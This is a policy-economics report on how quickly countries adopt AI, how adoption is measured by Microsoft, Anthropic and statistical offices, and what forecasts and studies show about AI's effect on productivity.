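Comin and Mestieri compared curves to measure how late each country adopted a technology and how intensively it used it. For telephones, they plotted the number of lines relative to GDP over time. The curve has much the same shape everywhere, with fast growth at first and slower growth later. If a country's curve is further to the right, telephones arrived later, and the distance gives the adoption lag. If it is lower, the country uses fewer telephones than its income would predict. The curve's height reflects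 what they call the intensity of use, which combines how many producers use a technology with how much each of them uses. Where records began too late to show the first telephones, they inferred the arrival date from how quickly growth was slowing. They kept only the 65% of estimates that were plausible and precise.

| Technology | Invented | Average lag (years) | Average intensity of use (West = 100) |
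|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 69 | 72 |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

Newer technologies have reached poor countries much sooner than older ones did, but the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use them has widened. Between 1820 and 2000, the average income of Western countries rose from 1.9 to 7.2 times that of other countries. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a model of economic growth, changes in adoption delays and intensity of use accounted for 75% of the increase in this income gap. Much of the increase came from delays in adoption in the nineteenth century and from less intensive use in the twentieth.

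Their model also gives a way to compare speed with depth. If a country has the same lag and the same intensity for every technology, its long-run income follows

income ∝ intensity^1.43 × e^(0.02 × (time − lag))

A country that adopted every technology one year later would be about 2% poorer. One that used every technology 10% less would be about 14% poorer, the same loss as from a delay of seven and a half years. The advantage of starting early also fades, unlike the advantage of deeper use. When a country has used a technology for four years, having started a year later is equivalent to using it about 9% less. After forty years, it is equivalent to using it about 1% less.

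That is a problem for Britain's speed target. A hosted model can reach most countries on the day of its release, so lags in first use should be short for everyone, and the large differences between countries should come from how deeply they use it.

The 75% figure comes from a model, and Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why some countries used technology more intensively. Good schools, reliable courts and plentiful credit could have raised both use and income. In that case, subsidising AI wouldn't have the effect the historical pattern suggests. More encouragingly for adopters, the Western group includes New Zealand, Finland and Denmark, which became rich even though they invented few of the 25 technologies.

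### Why AI might follow the pattern

Competition is the main reason to expect AI companies to pass most of the gains on to users. Frontier developers compete with one another and with free Chinese models that are not far behind. The price of a given level of ability has fallen very fast. OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-4 to read a million tokens in March 2023. In July 2024 it began charging 15 cents for GPT-4o mini, which did nearly as well on many tests. Customers who always want the newest model don't get reductions like that, but many tasks don't need it.

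The second reason is that a model is worth little until someone fits it into real work. When American factories first bought electric motors, many owners used one large motor to turn the same shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned, and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the flow of work. Motor manufacturers could not make those changes for them. Halter, the New Zealand cattle-technology company, likewise depends on data from real herds and on farmers changing how they manage their cattle, and a model developer in California has neither.

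This advantage may not last. In Ding's theory, engineers who know how to apply a technology play the decisive role, but AI agents could do more of this work, as they already do in the leading labs. In Drezner and colleagues, Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might drive its own diffusion by replacing workers. If it did, every country could adopt it quickly, so a well-trained workforce would be less of an advantage. The AI companies could also sell the finished service directly and keep the money that local firms would otherwise earn by adapting the model.

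### What AI companies could keep

Nordhaus's average comes from an economy in which many firms could copy one another. Frontier AI has few suppliers because entry is expensive, and some economists and policymakers expect these companies to keep much more than 2.2% of the value they create. AI companies usually charge by use, so their income grows as customers rely on them more, whereas the maker of a spinning machine was paid only once for it.

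How much frontier developers can charge depends on the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best models and open-weight or other cheap alternatives. Suppose a frontier model does office work worth $60,000 a year to a firm. With no competitors, the developer could charge almost all of that. But if the firm could run an open-weight model that brought it $54,000 after costs, the developer could charge at most $6,000. The premium will differ a lot between tasks, and may be close to nothing for summarising documents but very large for designing a drug. It would also grow if a lead at the frontier compounds, for instance because the best models help to build better ones.

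Investors seem to expect AI companies to keep a good deal of the value they create. If Anthropic's expected stock-market value of about $1.9 trillion were 2.2% of the benefit from its models, the total benefit would be worth about $86 trillion today. At the discount rate above, this implies gains of nearly $8 trillion a year, or about 7% of world output, from one company. The comparison is rough, since a share price also includes the ordinary return on capital. But investors must expect enormous gains, a share well above the historical average, or both, though they could be wrong, as they were in 2000.

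Anthropic spent nearly half of its second-quarter revenue on compute, so a large part of what its customers pay goes to chip designers and data-centre owners. This makes little difference to a country that imports AI if those companies are foreign too.

If AI companies keep a large share of the gains from AI, the case for building frontier models is stronger, but only for some countries. Suppose, for illustration, that AI raised output by 5% everywhere. New Zealand would gain $13 billion a year. Foreign developers would take about $0.3 billion of that if they kept 2.2%, and $3.9 billion if they kept 30%. Both sums are far below the $125 billion a year that Leicht's project would cost. The six G7 economies other than the United States would together gain about $1 trillion, and 12% of that would equal the project's cost. So large countries acting together have reason to worry about who gets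 the profits. New Zealand would do better to bargain for lower prices or buy into someone else's project.

### Renting a technology instead of owning it

Past inventors also had trouble stopping foreigners from using their inventions. Britain restricted the emigration of skilled artisans until 1824 and the export of much of its textile machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left anyway in 1789. He built spinning machines in Rhode Island, partly from memory, and Britain had no way to shut down a mill once it was running there.

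A developer can suddenly cut off a whole country's access to a hosted model, and customers' employees cannot take the weights. Countries rarely lost access to spindles, railways or cars so suddenly, so Comin and Mestieri's estimates are a poor guide to this risk. Wei and Solingen raise the same concern about Ding's theory, which deals mainly with institutions inside each country and gives little attention to dependence on foreign platforms.

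Renting a model also teaches the user less than owning a machine. Japanese and Korean companies bought foreign machines, learned to repair and copy them, and in time made better ones. The customer of a hosted model learns how to apply it but not how it works. Victor Seow, a historian who also contributed to Drezner and colleagues, stresses that a technology's power depends on upkeep as well as on how widely people use it. He recalls a Russian story in which local smiths fit tiny horseshoes to an English clockwork flea, which can then no longer dance. An open-weight model is closer to the machines of the nineteenth century, since its users can keep, study and further train it, but they have to do the upkeep themselves.

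## How is the speed of adoption measured, and who leads?

There is no public record of AI use comparable to the counts of telephone lines that let Comin and Mestieri follow the telephone's spread, because private companies run the main AI services and publish few figures by country. The best-known estimate is Microsoft's AI User Share, the percentage of a country's people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI (AI that produces text, images or computer code). It puts the UAE and Singapore far ahead of all other countries. Other measures put Israel or Denmark ahead, so a government's progress can look fast or slow depending on which measure it chooses.

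### How Microsoft estimates the share of people using AI

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, sets out a method that starts from telemetry, the usage data that Windows computers send to the company unless their owners opt out. The data show visits to 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Microsoft's own Copilot. They would probably miss an insurer's staff using a model built into the company's own claims software.

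The calculation begins with the share of Windows users who use AI, leaving out anyone with less than 90 minutes of use in a month. The 90 minutes seem to refer to time on the computer, not time with AI, because Misra and colleagues want to exclude people who rarely use the computer and would lower the figure. Someone who works in Windows all day and asks ChatGPT a few questions a month could therefore count as an AI user.

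Microsoft next estimates access to computers. It counts the active Windows devices in a country, divides by Windows' market share to estimate the total number of computers and tablets, and divides that by the working-age population. It then rescales the result so that the country with the fewest devices per person gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. The device factor is therefore a relative score, so a factor of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of adults own a computer.

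To include phones, Microsoft multiplies the desktop figure by the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic in that country. Some people use AI on both kinds of device, so it subtracts an estimate of the overlap:

desktop share = share of Windows users who use AI × device factor

mobile share = desktop share × mobile-to-desktop ratio

AI User Share = desktop share + mobile share − (desktop share × mobile share)

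Suppose 40% of a country's Windows users use AI and its device factor is 0.8. The desktop share is then 0.8 × 40% = 32%. If the mobile share is also 32%, the overlap is 32% of 32%, or 10.2%, and the total is 32 + 32 − 10.2 = 53.8%.

Estimating the overlap is the weakest step. Multiplying the two shares is correct only if people who use AI on a computer are no more likely than others to use it on a phone. Misra and colleagues accept that the true overlap is probably larger, and say this could make the result slightly too high. The error could be more than slight, since the total in the example would be 32% if exactly the same people used AI on both devices.

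A further correction deals with privacy settings. In parts of Europe the vast majority of Windows users refuse to share their data, so Microsoft blends those countries' figures with the world average:

adjusted share = r × country's share + (1 − r) × world average

Here r is the country's rate of data sharing divided by the average rate worldwide, and the correction applies only when r is below 1. If r is 0.5 and the world average is 20%, the 40% in the example becomes 30%. The desktop share falls to 24%, and the total to 24 + 24 − 5.8 = 42.2%. In Microsoft's ranking for the first quarter of 2026, the correction would have moved the country from third place, at 53.8%, to a tie with the UK for eighth.

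The same correction pulls the measured rate of change toward the world average. If AI use among that country's Windows users rose by six points while the world average rose by two, the adjusted figure would rise by only four. In countries with strict privacy habits, governments that moved quickly or slowly would therefore look closer to average than they were.

Microsoft doesn't rank countries with fewer than two million people individually, and uses regional averages for them where it can. This leaves out Estonia, Malta and Luxembourg, small rich states that might adopt AI quickly. Its data are also limited for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

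### The leaders in 2026

Microsoft published its AI adoption figures for the second quarter of 2026 on 21 September, covering 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). News outlets report different figures for the UAE, which ranks first. The Emirati newspaper البيان's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026) and the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) both give 73.3%, while the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives 70.1%. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives 70.1% as the UAE's first-quarter figure, so the Chinese article probably carried over an old number.

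| Country | Share, first half of 2025 | Rank | Share, second quarter of 2026 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 59.4% | 1 | 73.3% | 1 |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 2 | 64.3% | 2 |
| Ireland | 41.7% | 4 | 49.9% | 3 |
| France | 40.9% | 5 | 49.6% | 4 |
| Norway | 45.3% | 3 | 49.4% | 5 |
| Qatar | 35.7% | 10 | 43.5% | 10 |
| Australia | 34.5% | 11 | 40.7% | 11 |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 25 | 40.6% | 12 |
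| United States | 26.3% | 23 | 33.0% | 21 |
| World | 15.1% | – | 18.8% | – |

New Zealand and the UK ranked seventh and eighth in the first quarter, with 43.0% and 42.2%. In the second, no country fell between Qatar's 43.5% and Australia's 40.7%, so unless AI use dropped in either country, both were still in the top nine with at least 43.5%.

The UAE and Singapore lead by too much for small errors to explain, though Singapore is a city and would be more fairly compared with London or Paris than with Britain or France. Further down, the ranks mean little. In the first quarter, only 1.2 percentage points separated Newzealand in seventh place from Qatar in tenth, and the UK was 0.1 points ahead of the Netherlands. Microsoft's tables include no margins of error, but the choices about overlap and data sharing could easily change a country's figure by more than these gaps.

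South Korea's rise is the most striking change. It gained 3.5 points in the second quarter alone, according to Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*. The United States, where companies make most of the frontier models, ranked only 21st. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* notes that leadership in innovation and infrastructure doesn't by itself lead to wide use. The figures support part of the fast-adopter argument, since several countries without a leading AI developer have a higher proportion of users than the United States.

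### What Anthropic and the statistical offices count

Anthropic publishes an AI Usage Index for its assistant, Claude. The index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a country with 1% of working-age people and 3% of the use scores 3. In the data for August 2025, Israel led with 7.0, followed by Singapore at 4.6, New Zealand and Australia at about 4.1, and South Korea at 3.7.

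Anthropic and Microsoft rank the G7 countries very differently. Anthropic gives the United States a score of 3.6, Canada 2.9, the UK 2.7 and France 1.9, with Japan and Germany close behind France. Microsoft puts France first and the United States fourth.

One reason is that Anthropic measures the amount of use, whereas Microsoft counts users. A programmer who starts 500 conversations with Claude adds as much to the index as 500 people who start one each. More than a third of the conversations concerned software, which favours countries with many programmers, such as Israel. The index also covers only one company's product, so a country where most people prefer ChatGPT or Mistral's assistant gets a low score however much they use it. And because scores are relative, they would all stay the same if Claude use doubled everywhere, so the index can't show how quickly the world is adopting AI.

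Heavy users can distort any measure of usage volume in a small country. Misra and colleagues point to a World Bank ranking of countries by visits to ChatGPT's website per internet user, which put Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis at the top.

Statistical offices ask businesses and households directly. Their answers depend on who is asked and what counts as use.

| Survey | Who and what it counts | Result |
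|---|---|---|
| Eurostat, businesses | EU firms with at least 10 workers that use one or more listed AI technologies | 20% in 2025 |
| Eurostat, individuals | People aged 16 to 74 who used generative AI in the previous three months | 33% in 2025 |
| UK Office for National Statistics (ONS) | Businesses that say they currently use some form of AI | 23% in September 2025 |
| US Census Bureau | Businesses that used AI in any function in the previous two weeks | About 17% in late 2025 |
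| Statistics Canada | Businesses that used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous year | 12% in the second quarter of 2025 |

The figures for late 2026 are almost certainly higher, as all of these rates had been rising quickly. But the table can't be used as a ranking at any date, because the surveys ask different questions. Until late 2025, the US Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. It then asked about "any of its business functions", which also include marketing and bookkeeping, and the new wording raised the figure to about 17%. Canada's question resembles the older American one, so Canada's 12% probably understates its position.

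Measured adoption also depends on the size of the firms surveyed. Suppose a country has 90 small firms, of which 10% use AI, and 10 large ones, of which 60% do. Adoption would be 15% in a survey of all the firms and 60% in a survey of only the large ones. Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten workers, most of which adopt new technology late, whereas the ONS includes them. Misra and colleagues quote a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 78% of companies used AI in at least one function. McKinsey's respondents came disproportionately from large organisations, and a company counted as using AI even if only one team did.

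The sources differ widely on Denmark. In Eurostat's 2025 surveys, it had the highest AI use in the EU among both firms (42%) and individuals (48%). Only 20% of Italians said they had used generative AI, less than half the Danish share. In Microsoft's figures for the second half of that year, the two countries were almost level, with Denmark at 28.7% and Italy at 27.8%. If many Danes refuse to share data, the blending correction would pull Denmark's figure down towards the world average, which could explain some of the discrepancy. Another possible explanation is that Microsoft has to assume that people with Apple computers behave like people with Windows ones. Neither explanation is established, but for Denmark the household survey seems the safer guide because it asks people what they do.

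France has the opposite pattern. In 2024 only 10% of French firms with at least ten workers used AI, below the EU average of 13.5%, yet Microsoft ranked France fifth in the world for use by individuals in the first half of 2025. New Zealand's ministry thought the country lagged, based on how few of its small firms planned to use AI, while Microsoft ranks it seventh for use by individuals and Anthropic ranks it fourth. These findings can all be true, because employees may use chatbots at home, or at work without telling anyone, long before their firm's owner has a plan for AI.

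Surveys of individuals can also differ widely from telemetry. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of American adults under 65 used generative AI in August 2025, roughly twice Microsoft's figure for the country in the same half-year. Their survey counts anyone who reports any use, on any device. Microsoft's method infers phone use from web traffic and may miss people who use AI mainly through phone apps.

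### Breadth and depth

Nearly all these measures show how widely AI is used, not how intensively, so an employee who asks it for a synonym counts as much as one who has handed it half of their job.

AI adoption can be broader in one country but deeper in another. If 70% of workers in one country use AI for 2% of their hours, AI is involved in 1.4% of all work there. If 30% of workers in another use it for 10% of their hours, the figure is 3%. Bick, Blandin and Deming measured this share directly for the United States, and found that workers spent 5.7% of their hours using generative AI in August 2025, up from 4.1% nine months earlier. The share was small even though most adults under 65 were already users.

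Spending is another sign of the depth of adoption. UAE businesses that paid for an AI tool typically spent AED 268 (about $73) a month between July and September 2026, according to a newswire release in IT Business Net's *The UAE’s AI Adoption Is a World Record* (2026). That is enough for three individual subscriptions at $20 each, which suggests that most paying firms in the world's leading country for adoption have given a few employees a chatbot rather than rebuilt their operations. Low spending doesn't prove shallow use, though, because AI has become much cheaper and some good models are free. A measure based on spending would also rate a country more highly if its firms overpaid.

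Anthropic measures how often users delegate complete tasks to Claude. The share of conversations in which they did so rose from 27% in late 2024 to 39% in August 2025. This may reflect deeper use, but people in countries with high use per person tended to delegate less and collaborate with Claude more, even after Anthropic allowed for differences in the tasks. A high rate of delegation can mean that people trust AI with serious work, or that they copy its answers without checking them.

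Programming is better recorded than most work. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, received 78% more uploads of code changes in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Microsoft reports a 129% increase in Japan, although the country ranked only 48th for its share of AI users. Proposed code changes associated with AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. These numbers show that programming is changing quickly, but agents may upload many small changes where a person would have uploaded one, so the amount of useful software has probably grown less than the number of uploads.

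The hardest thing to measure is whether firms have reorganised their work, as factories eventually did for electric motors. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 21% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said that they had fundamentally redesigned at least some workflows, but that figure depends heavily on what each respondent considered fundamental. *Taiwan outpaces world in AI adoption, but firms lack strategy, Microsoft finds* (Jing, 2026) reports that, according to Microsoft, workers in Taiwan are advancing faster than corporate strategy. A country in that position would score well on AI User Share even if most of its firms still worked as before.

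### What "fastest in the G7" could mean

People often call the country with the highest level of adoption the "fastest adopter", but speed is a rate of change, and there are several reasonable ways to measure it. Microsoft (2026) wrote that adoption in the Global North (roughly, the richer countries) grew nearly twice as fast as in the Global South in the second half of 2025. The share of users rose by 1.8 percentage points in the North and 1.0 in the South. Relative to their starting levels, however, the two grew at almost the same rate, by 7.9% in the North and 7.6% in the South.

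Percentage-point gains and percentage growth are both biased measures of adoption speed. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. Percentage-point gains are largest in the middle of the curve, which favours countries that are about halfway, while percentage growth is highest at the beginning, which favours latecomers. A fairer comparison uses the number of users per non-user. On a standard S-curve (a logistic curve), this ratio grows at a constant rate, so countries at different stages can be compared. For example, the ratio doubles when a country goes from 20% to 33%, from one user for every four non-users to one for every two, and it also doubles when a country goes from 50% to 67%.

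The table applies each definition to Microsoft's estimates from the first half of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026.

| Country | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Points gained | Growth in share | Growth in users per non-user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 40.9% | 47.8% | 6.9 | 17% | 32% |
| UK | 36.4% | 42.2% | 5.8 | 16% | 28% |
| Canada | 33.5% | 37.3% | 3.8 | 11% | 18% |
| United States | 26.3% | 31.3% | 5.0 | 19% | 28% |
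| Germany | 26.5% | 31.1% | 4.6 | 17% | 25% |
| Italy | 25.8% | 30.2% | 4.4 | 17% | 24% |
| Japan | 16.7% | 22.5% | 5.8 | 34% | 45% |

The UK ranks second for level of use, joint second for points gained, and sixth out of seven for percentage growth. In growth of users per non-user, it is level with the United States and behind Japan and France. France had passed 42.2% in the middle of 2025, about eight months ahead of the UK. Kendall announced the goal in January 2026, so these figures mostly cover the period before the announcement and can't show whether the policy is working.

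Business surveys by national statistical offices would give yet another answer. In these surveys, the share of firms using AI rose between 2023 and 2025 from 9% to 23% in the UK, from 12% to 26% in Germany and from 5% to 16% in Italy. Britain and Germany each gained 14 percentage points, while Italy's rate more than tripled. Only the British survey includes the smallest firms, so Britain may have done somewhat better than this comparison suggests.

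On Anthropic's index, Britain would be fastest if its share of the world's Claude use increased more than the other six countries' shares did. That would be an odd target for a government, since a switch from one American company's product to another's would count as progress. The best target for depth of use would be something like the share of working hours in which people use AI, but no official series seems to cover all seven countries.

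The British government does not appear to have said which measure it has in mind. Unless it names one, ministers can later claim success, and their opponents failure, by choosing whichever definition suits them. A target for the level and depth of use by some future date would fit Kendall's argument better than a growth rate. AI use can grow very quickly for a year in a country that started late, as Japan did, and the country can still have fewer users than any other member of the group.

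### How much of the lead comes from income

Rich countries use AI more. Misra and colleagues compared countries' AI User Share with their GDP per head and found a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean that the countries ranked in the same order on both measures. Anthropic found that countries with 1% higher GDP per head used Claude about 0.7% more per working-age person. At that rate, a country twice as rich as another would use it about 60% more.

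Part of Microsoft's correlation comes from how it calculates the share. The formula multiplies AI use by a device factor that runs from 0.1 to about 1, and this factor is higher in rich countries because people there own more computers. The adjustment is reasonable, since someone with no device can't use a chatbot.

Internet access accounts for much of the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries. Misra and colleagues found that 17% of working-age people used AI across the 111 economies with enough data of their own, but only 9% did in the 15 with the lowest internet access. When they divided the number of users by the population with internet access, the 15 averaged 23%, slightly more than the 20% in the other economies. In Pakistan the figure rises from 10% to 33%. But this method can exaggerate AI use where few people have internet access. It gives 55% for Burundi, where the underlying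 estimate is an average from East African neighbours, so the result is not good evidence of high use among Burundians with internet access.

Income explains much less among rich countries. In most of them, between 25% and 45% of people used AI in the first half of 2025. The share was 26% in Finland and 38% in New Zealand, although Finland was slightly richer. Jordan, with GDP per head of about $4,500, had about the same share as Finland. Within the G7, the rank correlation between income and AI use was only about 0.3, which could easily be chance with seven countries.

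Government policy could explain part of these gaps, and Microsoft says the leading countries invested early in digital infrastructure, AI skills and government use of AI. But it chose its examples, the UAE, Singapore, Norway, Ireland, France and Spain, after seeing that they lead. To show that the investment caused their lead, Microsoft would also have to look for countries that invested just as early and did not lead. Wealth could also have caused both the investment and the use of AI, since a rich government can afford better digital services and its citizens can afford better computers.

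Better models, including foreign ones, can also raise adoption, whatever a government does. Microsoft links South Korea's jump in late 2025 to the release of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models. A South Korean minister who had launched an adoption programme in summer 2025 could have cited that steep rise as a success, though it came largely from OpenAI's release. China's share rose from 8% to 20% after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its popular free assistant in January 2025.

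A fairer test would compare a country with others of similar income and language, before and after its policy began. English-speaking countries gained little from AI models' improvement in Korean and Japanese, so Australia and Canada are better comparisons for New Zealand and Britain than South Korea is. New Zealand, which published its strategy in July 2025, ranked seventh both before and after. From the first half of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, its adoption rate rose by 5.4 percentage points, compared with 5.0 in Australia, 5.8 in Britain and 3.8 in Canada.

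## What has AI adoption been shown to add to productivity?

Using AI sooner than other countries benefits a country only if it makes people more productive, and governments have mostly relied on forecasts that it will. The forecast behind British policy comes from the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025). In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, they estimated that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of labour productivity (output per worker or per hour) in Britain and the United States over ten years, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan. The upper estimate for Britain would be comparable to what computers contributed in the United States during the 1990s boom.

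### How the OECD forecast works

The core of the method is a multiplication:

efficiency gain = time saved per task × share of tasks exposed to AI × rise in the share of firms using AI

Filippucci and colleagues put the time saved at 30%, the average of the three most precise estimates from studies of individual workers. Such studies have found gains from 14% in customer service to 56% in coding. A task is exposed if AI can help someone finish it much faster. Between 50% and 80% of tasks are exposed in industries such as finance and software, compared with 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction. Britain's forecast gain is relatively large partly because its five most exposed industries produce about 23% of its output, whereas the same industries produce about 15% in Japan, Italy and Germany.

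The adoption figures are the least certain. Filippucci and colleagues want to count only firms that use AI regularly in their core business. No comparable British survey does that, so they predicted Britain's current rate from its digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries. They projected adoption to 2034 along the paths of older technologies, using electricity for the slow scenario, computers and the internet for the medium one, and mobile phones for the rapid one. The UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026) interprets their projection for Britain as a rise from 5% of firms in 2024 to 30% in the slow scenario, 47% in the medium one or 60% in the rapid one.

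The table reconstructs the British results from these inputs. The exposure shares are the values needed to reproduce those results, assuming that effects between industries roughly cancel out. The last column is about 1.5 times the yearly efficiency gain because firms that become more efficient usually buy more equipment, which also raises output per worker.

| Scenario | Rise in adoption by 2034 | Tasks exposed | Efficiency gain over ten years | Added to labour productivity growth |
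|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, with 2023 AI | 25 points | 35% | 2.6% | 0.39 points a year |
| Medium, with better software | 42 points | 53% | 6.7% | 0.97 points a year |
| Rapid, with better software | 55 points | 53% | 8.7% | 1.26 points a year |

The result depends heavily on the assumed adoption rate. If adoption in the medium scenario rose by only 25 points and nothing else changed, the yearly gain would fall from 0.97 to 0.59 points. Raising the share of exposed tasks from 35% to 53% increases the gain by about half, while moving from slow to rapid adoption more than doubles it. A minister can fairly cite the forecast to show how much might depend on adoption, but not as evidence that adoption raises productivity, because the 30% saving is also an assumption. The method also assumes that a firm that adopts AI uses it for every exposed task, which few firms do.

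Gains in one industry also affect the others. *Miracle or Myth* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), an earlier OECD study, describes two such effects. Cheaper accounting and software reduce costs for every builder and hospital that buys them, which adds to the total productivity gain. But the industries that AI barely improves can come to make up more of the economy, which reduces the total gain. Economists call this Baumol's growth disease. Suppose 100 people work in finance and 100 in care homes, each producing one unit, and AI doubles what a finance worker can produce. Averaging the gains in the two industries gives 50% more output. But if customers want the two services in equal amounts, people will move into care work until 67 finance workers produce 133 units and 133 carers produce another 133, so total output rises by only 33%.

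### The £140 billion and other large sums

British ministers have converted the OECD's percentages into pounds, but have given different dates for the gain. The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026) gives a range of £55 billion to £140 billion by 2030. A day after it was published, Reeves told the AI Adoption Summit that AI could add up to £140 billion of output by 2035.

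The British government estimates that AI could add about £140 billion to the UK's output in 2030 in the rapid scenario, the most optimistic of three. The medium scenario gives £117 billion and the slow one £55 billion, and the government calls the whole estimate highly uncertain. It based these sums on the OECD paper *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, which covers ten years and gives a range in percentage points. According to the government's published method, productivity in the rapid scenario is 13.5% higher in 2034 than it would otherwise be. Officials assumed that adoption in 2030 would be 37% of its 2034 level, which reduces that year's gain to 5%, or about £140 billion in a £2,840 billion economy. The same method would give more than £380 billion for 2034, even if the economy otherwise stopped growing in 2030.

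Other official figures come from companies that earn more if governments believe them, though the companies may have calculated them honestly. New Zealand's strategy quotes Microsoft's estimate of a NZ$76 billion gain by 2038. The UK government's *Executive summary with introduction and next steps* (2025) repeated an estimate of up to £400 billion by 2030 from a report on Google's impact in the UK, which is nearly three times the top of the government's own range for 2030.

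### Why Acemoglu's estimate was ten times lower

In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used the same kind of multiplication to estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) in the United States by at most 0.66% over ten years. The OECD's medium scenario for Britain implies 6.7%.

The two forecasts assume that AI saves a similar amount of time in a task, 27% for Acemoglu and 30% for the OECD. They differ mainly in how much of the economy's work they expect AI to reach. Acemoglu took about 20% of tasks as exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, a share taken from research on computer vision. Together, these figures give 4.6% of all work. In the OECD's medium scenario, 53% of tasks are exposed and adoption rises by 42 percentage points, which gives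 22% of all work, nearly five times as much. The rest of the gap between the forecasts arises because Acemoglu applied the saving only to labour costs, which reduces it to about 14% of the total cost of a task, whereas the OECD applied it to all costs.

Other forecasters have also got very different results from this formula. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's paper with one from the same year by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula with different inputs. Filippucci and colleagues put Acemoglu's result at about 0.1 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year, and Aghion and Bunel's at about 1 percentage point.

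Newer evidence suggests that Acemoglu's ten-year forecast of 4.6% was too low. American workers already spent 5.7% of their hours using generative AI in August 2025, little more than a year after the forecast. Hours of use are not the same as the share of tasks that AI makes cheaper, but his figure now looks very cautious. He also had to base it on what models could do in 2023, before AI agents could carry out long pieces of work. The evidence is less encouraging on whether each adopter gains as much as the OECD assumes.

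### What workers have gained

The experiments behind the forecasts mostly gave people a well-defined task and measured how quickly they finished it. In the experiment that produced the 56% figure, 95 programmers had to write a simple web server, half of them with an AI assistant. Few programmers spend their whole week on such tasks. The customer-service study instead followed more than 5,000 workers in their normal jobs, and beginners gained the most.

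Experiments with AI agents have given mixed results. Harang Ju and Sinan Aral of MIT randomly paired 2,310 people with either another person or an AI agent to make advertisements. Output per person was 60% higher in the pairs with an agent, and the advertisements did about equally well when shown to the public. In early 2025, METR tested 16 experienced software developers on 246 tasks in code they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed they had been 20% faster. When METR repeated the work with newer tools, it found signs of a speed-up but considered its estimate unreliable, because many developers would no longer submit tasks they might have to do without AI. The agents on sale in late 2026 are far more capable than those in either experiment, so both are poor guides to what agents can do now. METR's finding that developers misjudged their own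 speed matters more, because much of the evidence from companies consists of people's own estimates.

The best data on ordinary workers come from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 people in 7,000 workplaces, across 11 occupations in which chatbots should matter most, including software developers, accountants, journalists and teachers. It linked their answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and compared how earnings changed for people who used chatbots and for similar people who did not. The average difference was close to zero, and the study ruled out an effect larger than 2% in either direction. It found no effect even among people who used chatbots every day or whose employers provided tools and training.

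Pay and hours don't measure output, since a worker could produce more while the employer kept the gain or customers got better work. Humlum and Vestergaard had firms' accounts only up to 2022, so they could not test productivity directly. But the workers' own reports also point to a small effect, with average time savings of 3% in an earlier version of the study (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025). The OECD's medium scenario implies that an adopting firm becomes about 16% more efficient (53% of tasks, with a 30% saving on each). The Danish figure is less than a fifth of that, even though the study covered occupations where the saving should be unusually large.

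The average combines very different workplaces. Where the employer encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and trained people, 28% of workers used one daily and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Where the employer did none of these things, about 7% used one daily. Employers that trained their staff may have had keener staff to begin with, so training probably explains only part of the difference.

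### What firms have gained

Firms that use AI are usually more productive than firms that don't, but they often were before they adopted it. An OECD study of firms, *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, attributes part of the advantage to the skills and technology that adopters already had. To measure what AI adds, a study has to separate its effect from that of being a well-run company.

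*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, is the most serious attempt to measure the effect in Europe, with data on more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States. It matches each European firm with similar American firms and uses their adoption rate instead of its own. This removes the most obvious source of error, which is that well-managed firms may be both more productive and more likely to adopt AI. A Spanish manufacturer's good management can't have caused American manufacturers to buy AI. The paper estimates that adoption raised labour productivity by 4% in the short run, with the largest gains in medium and large firms. Employment did not fall, and wages rose. However, something else, such as growing demand for their products, may have lifted the same kinds of firm on both continents at once.

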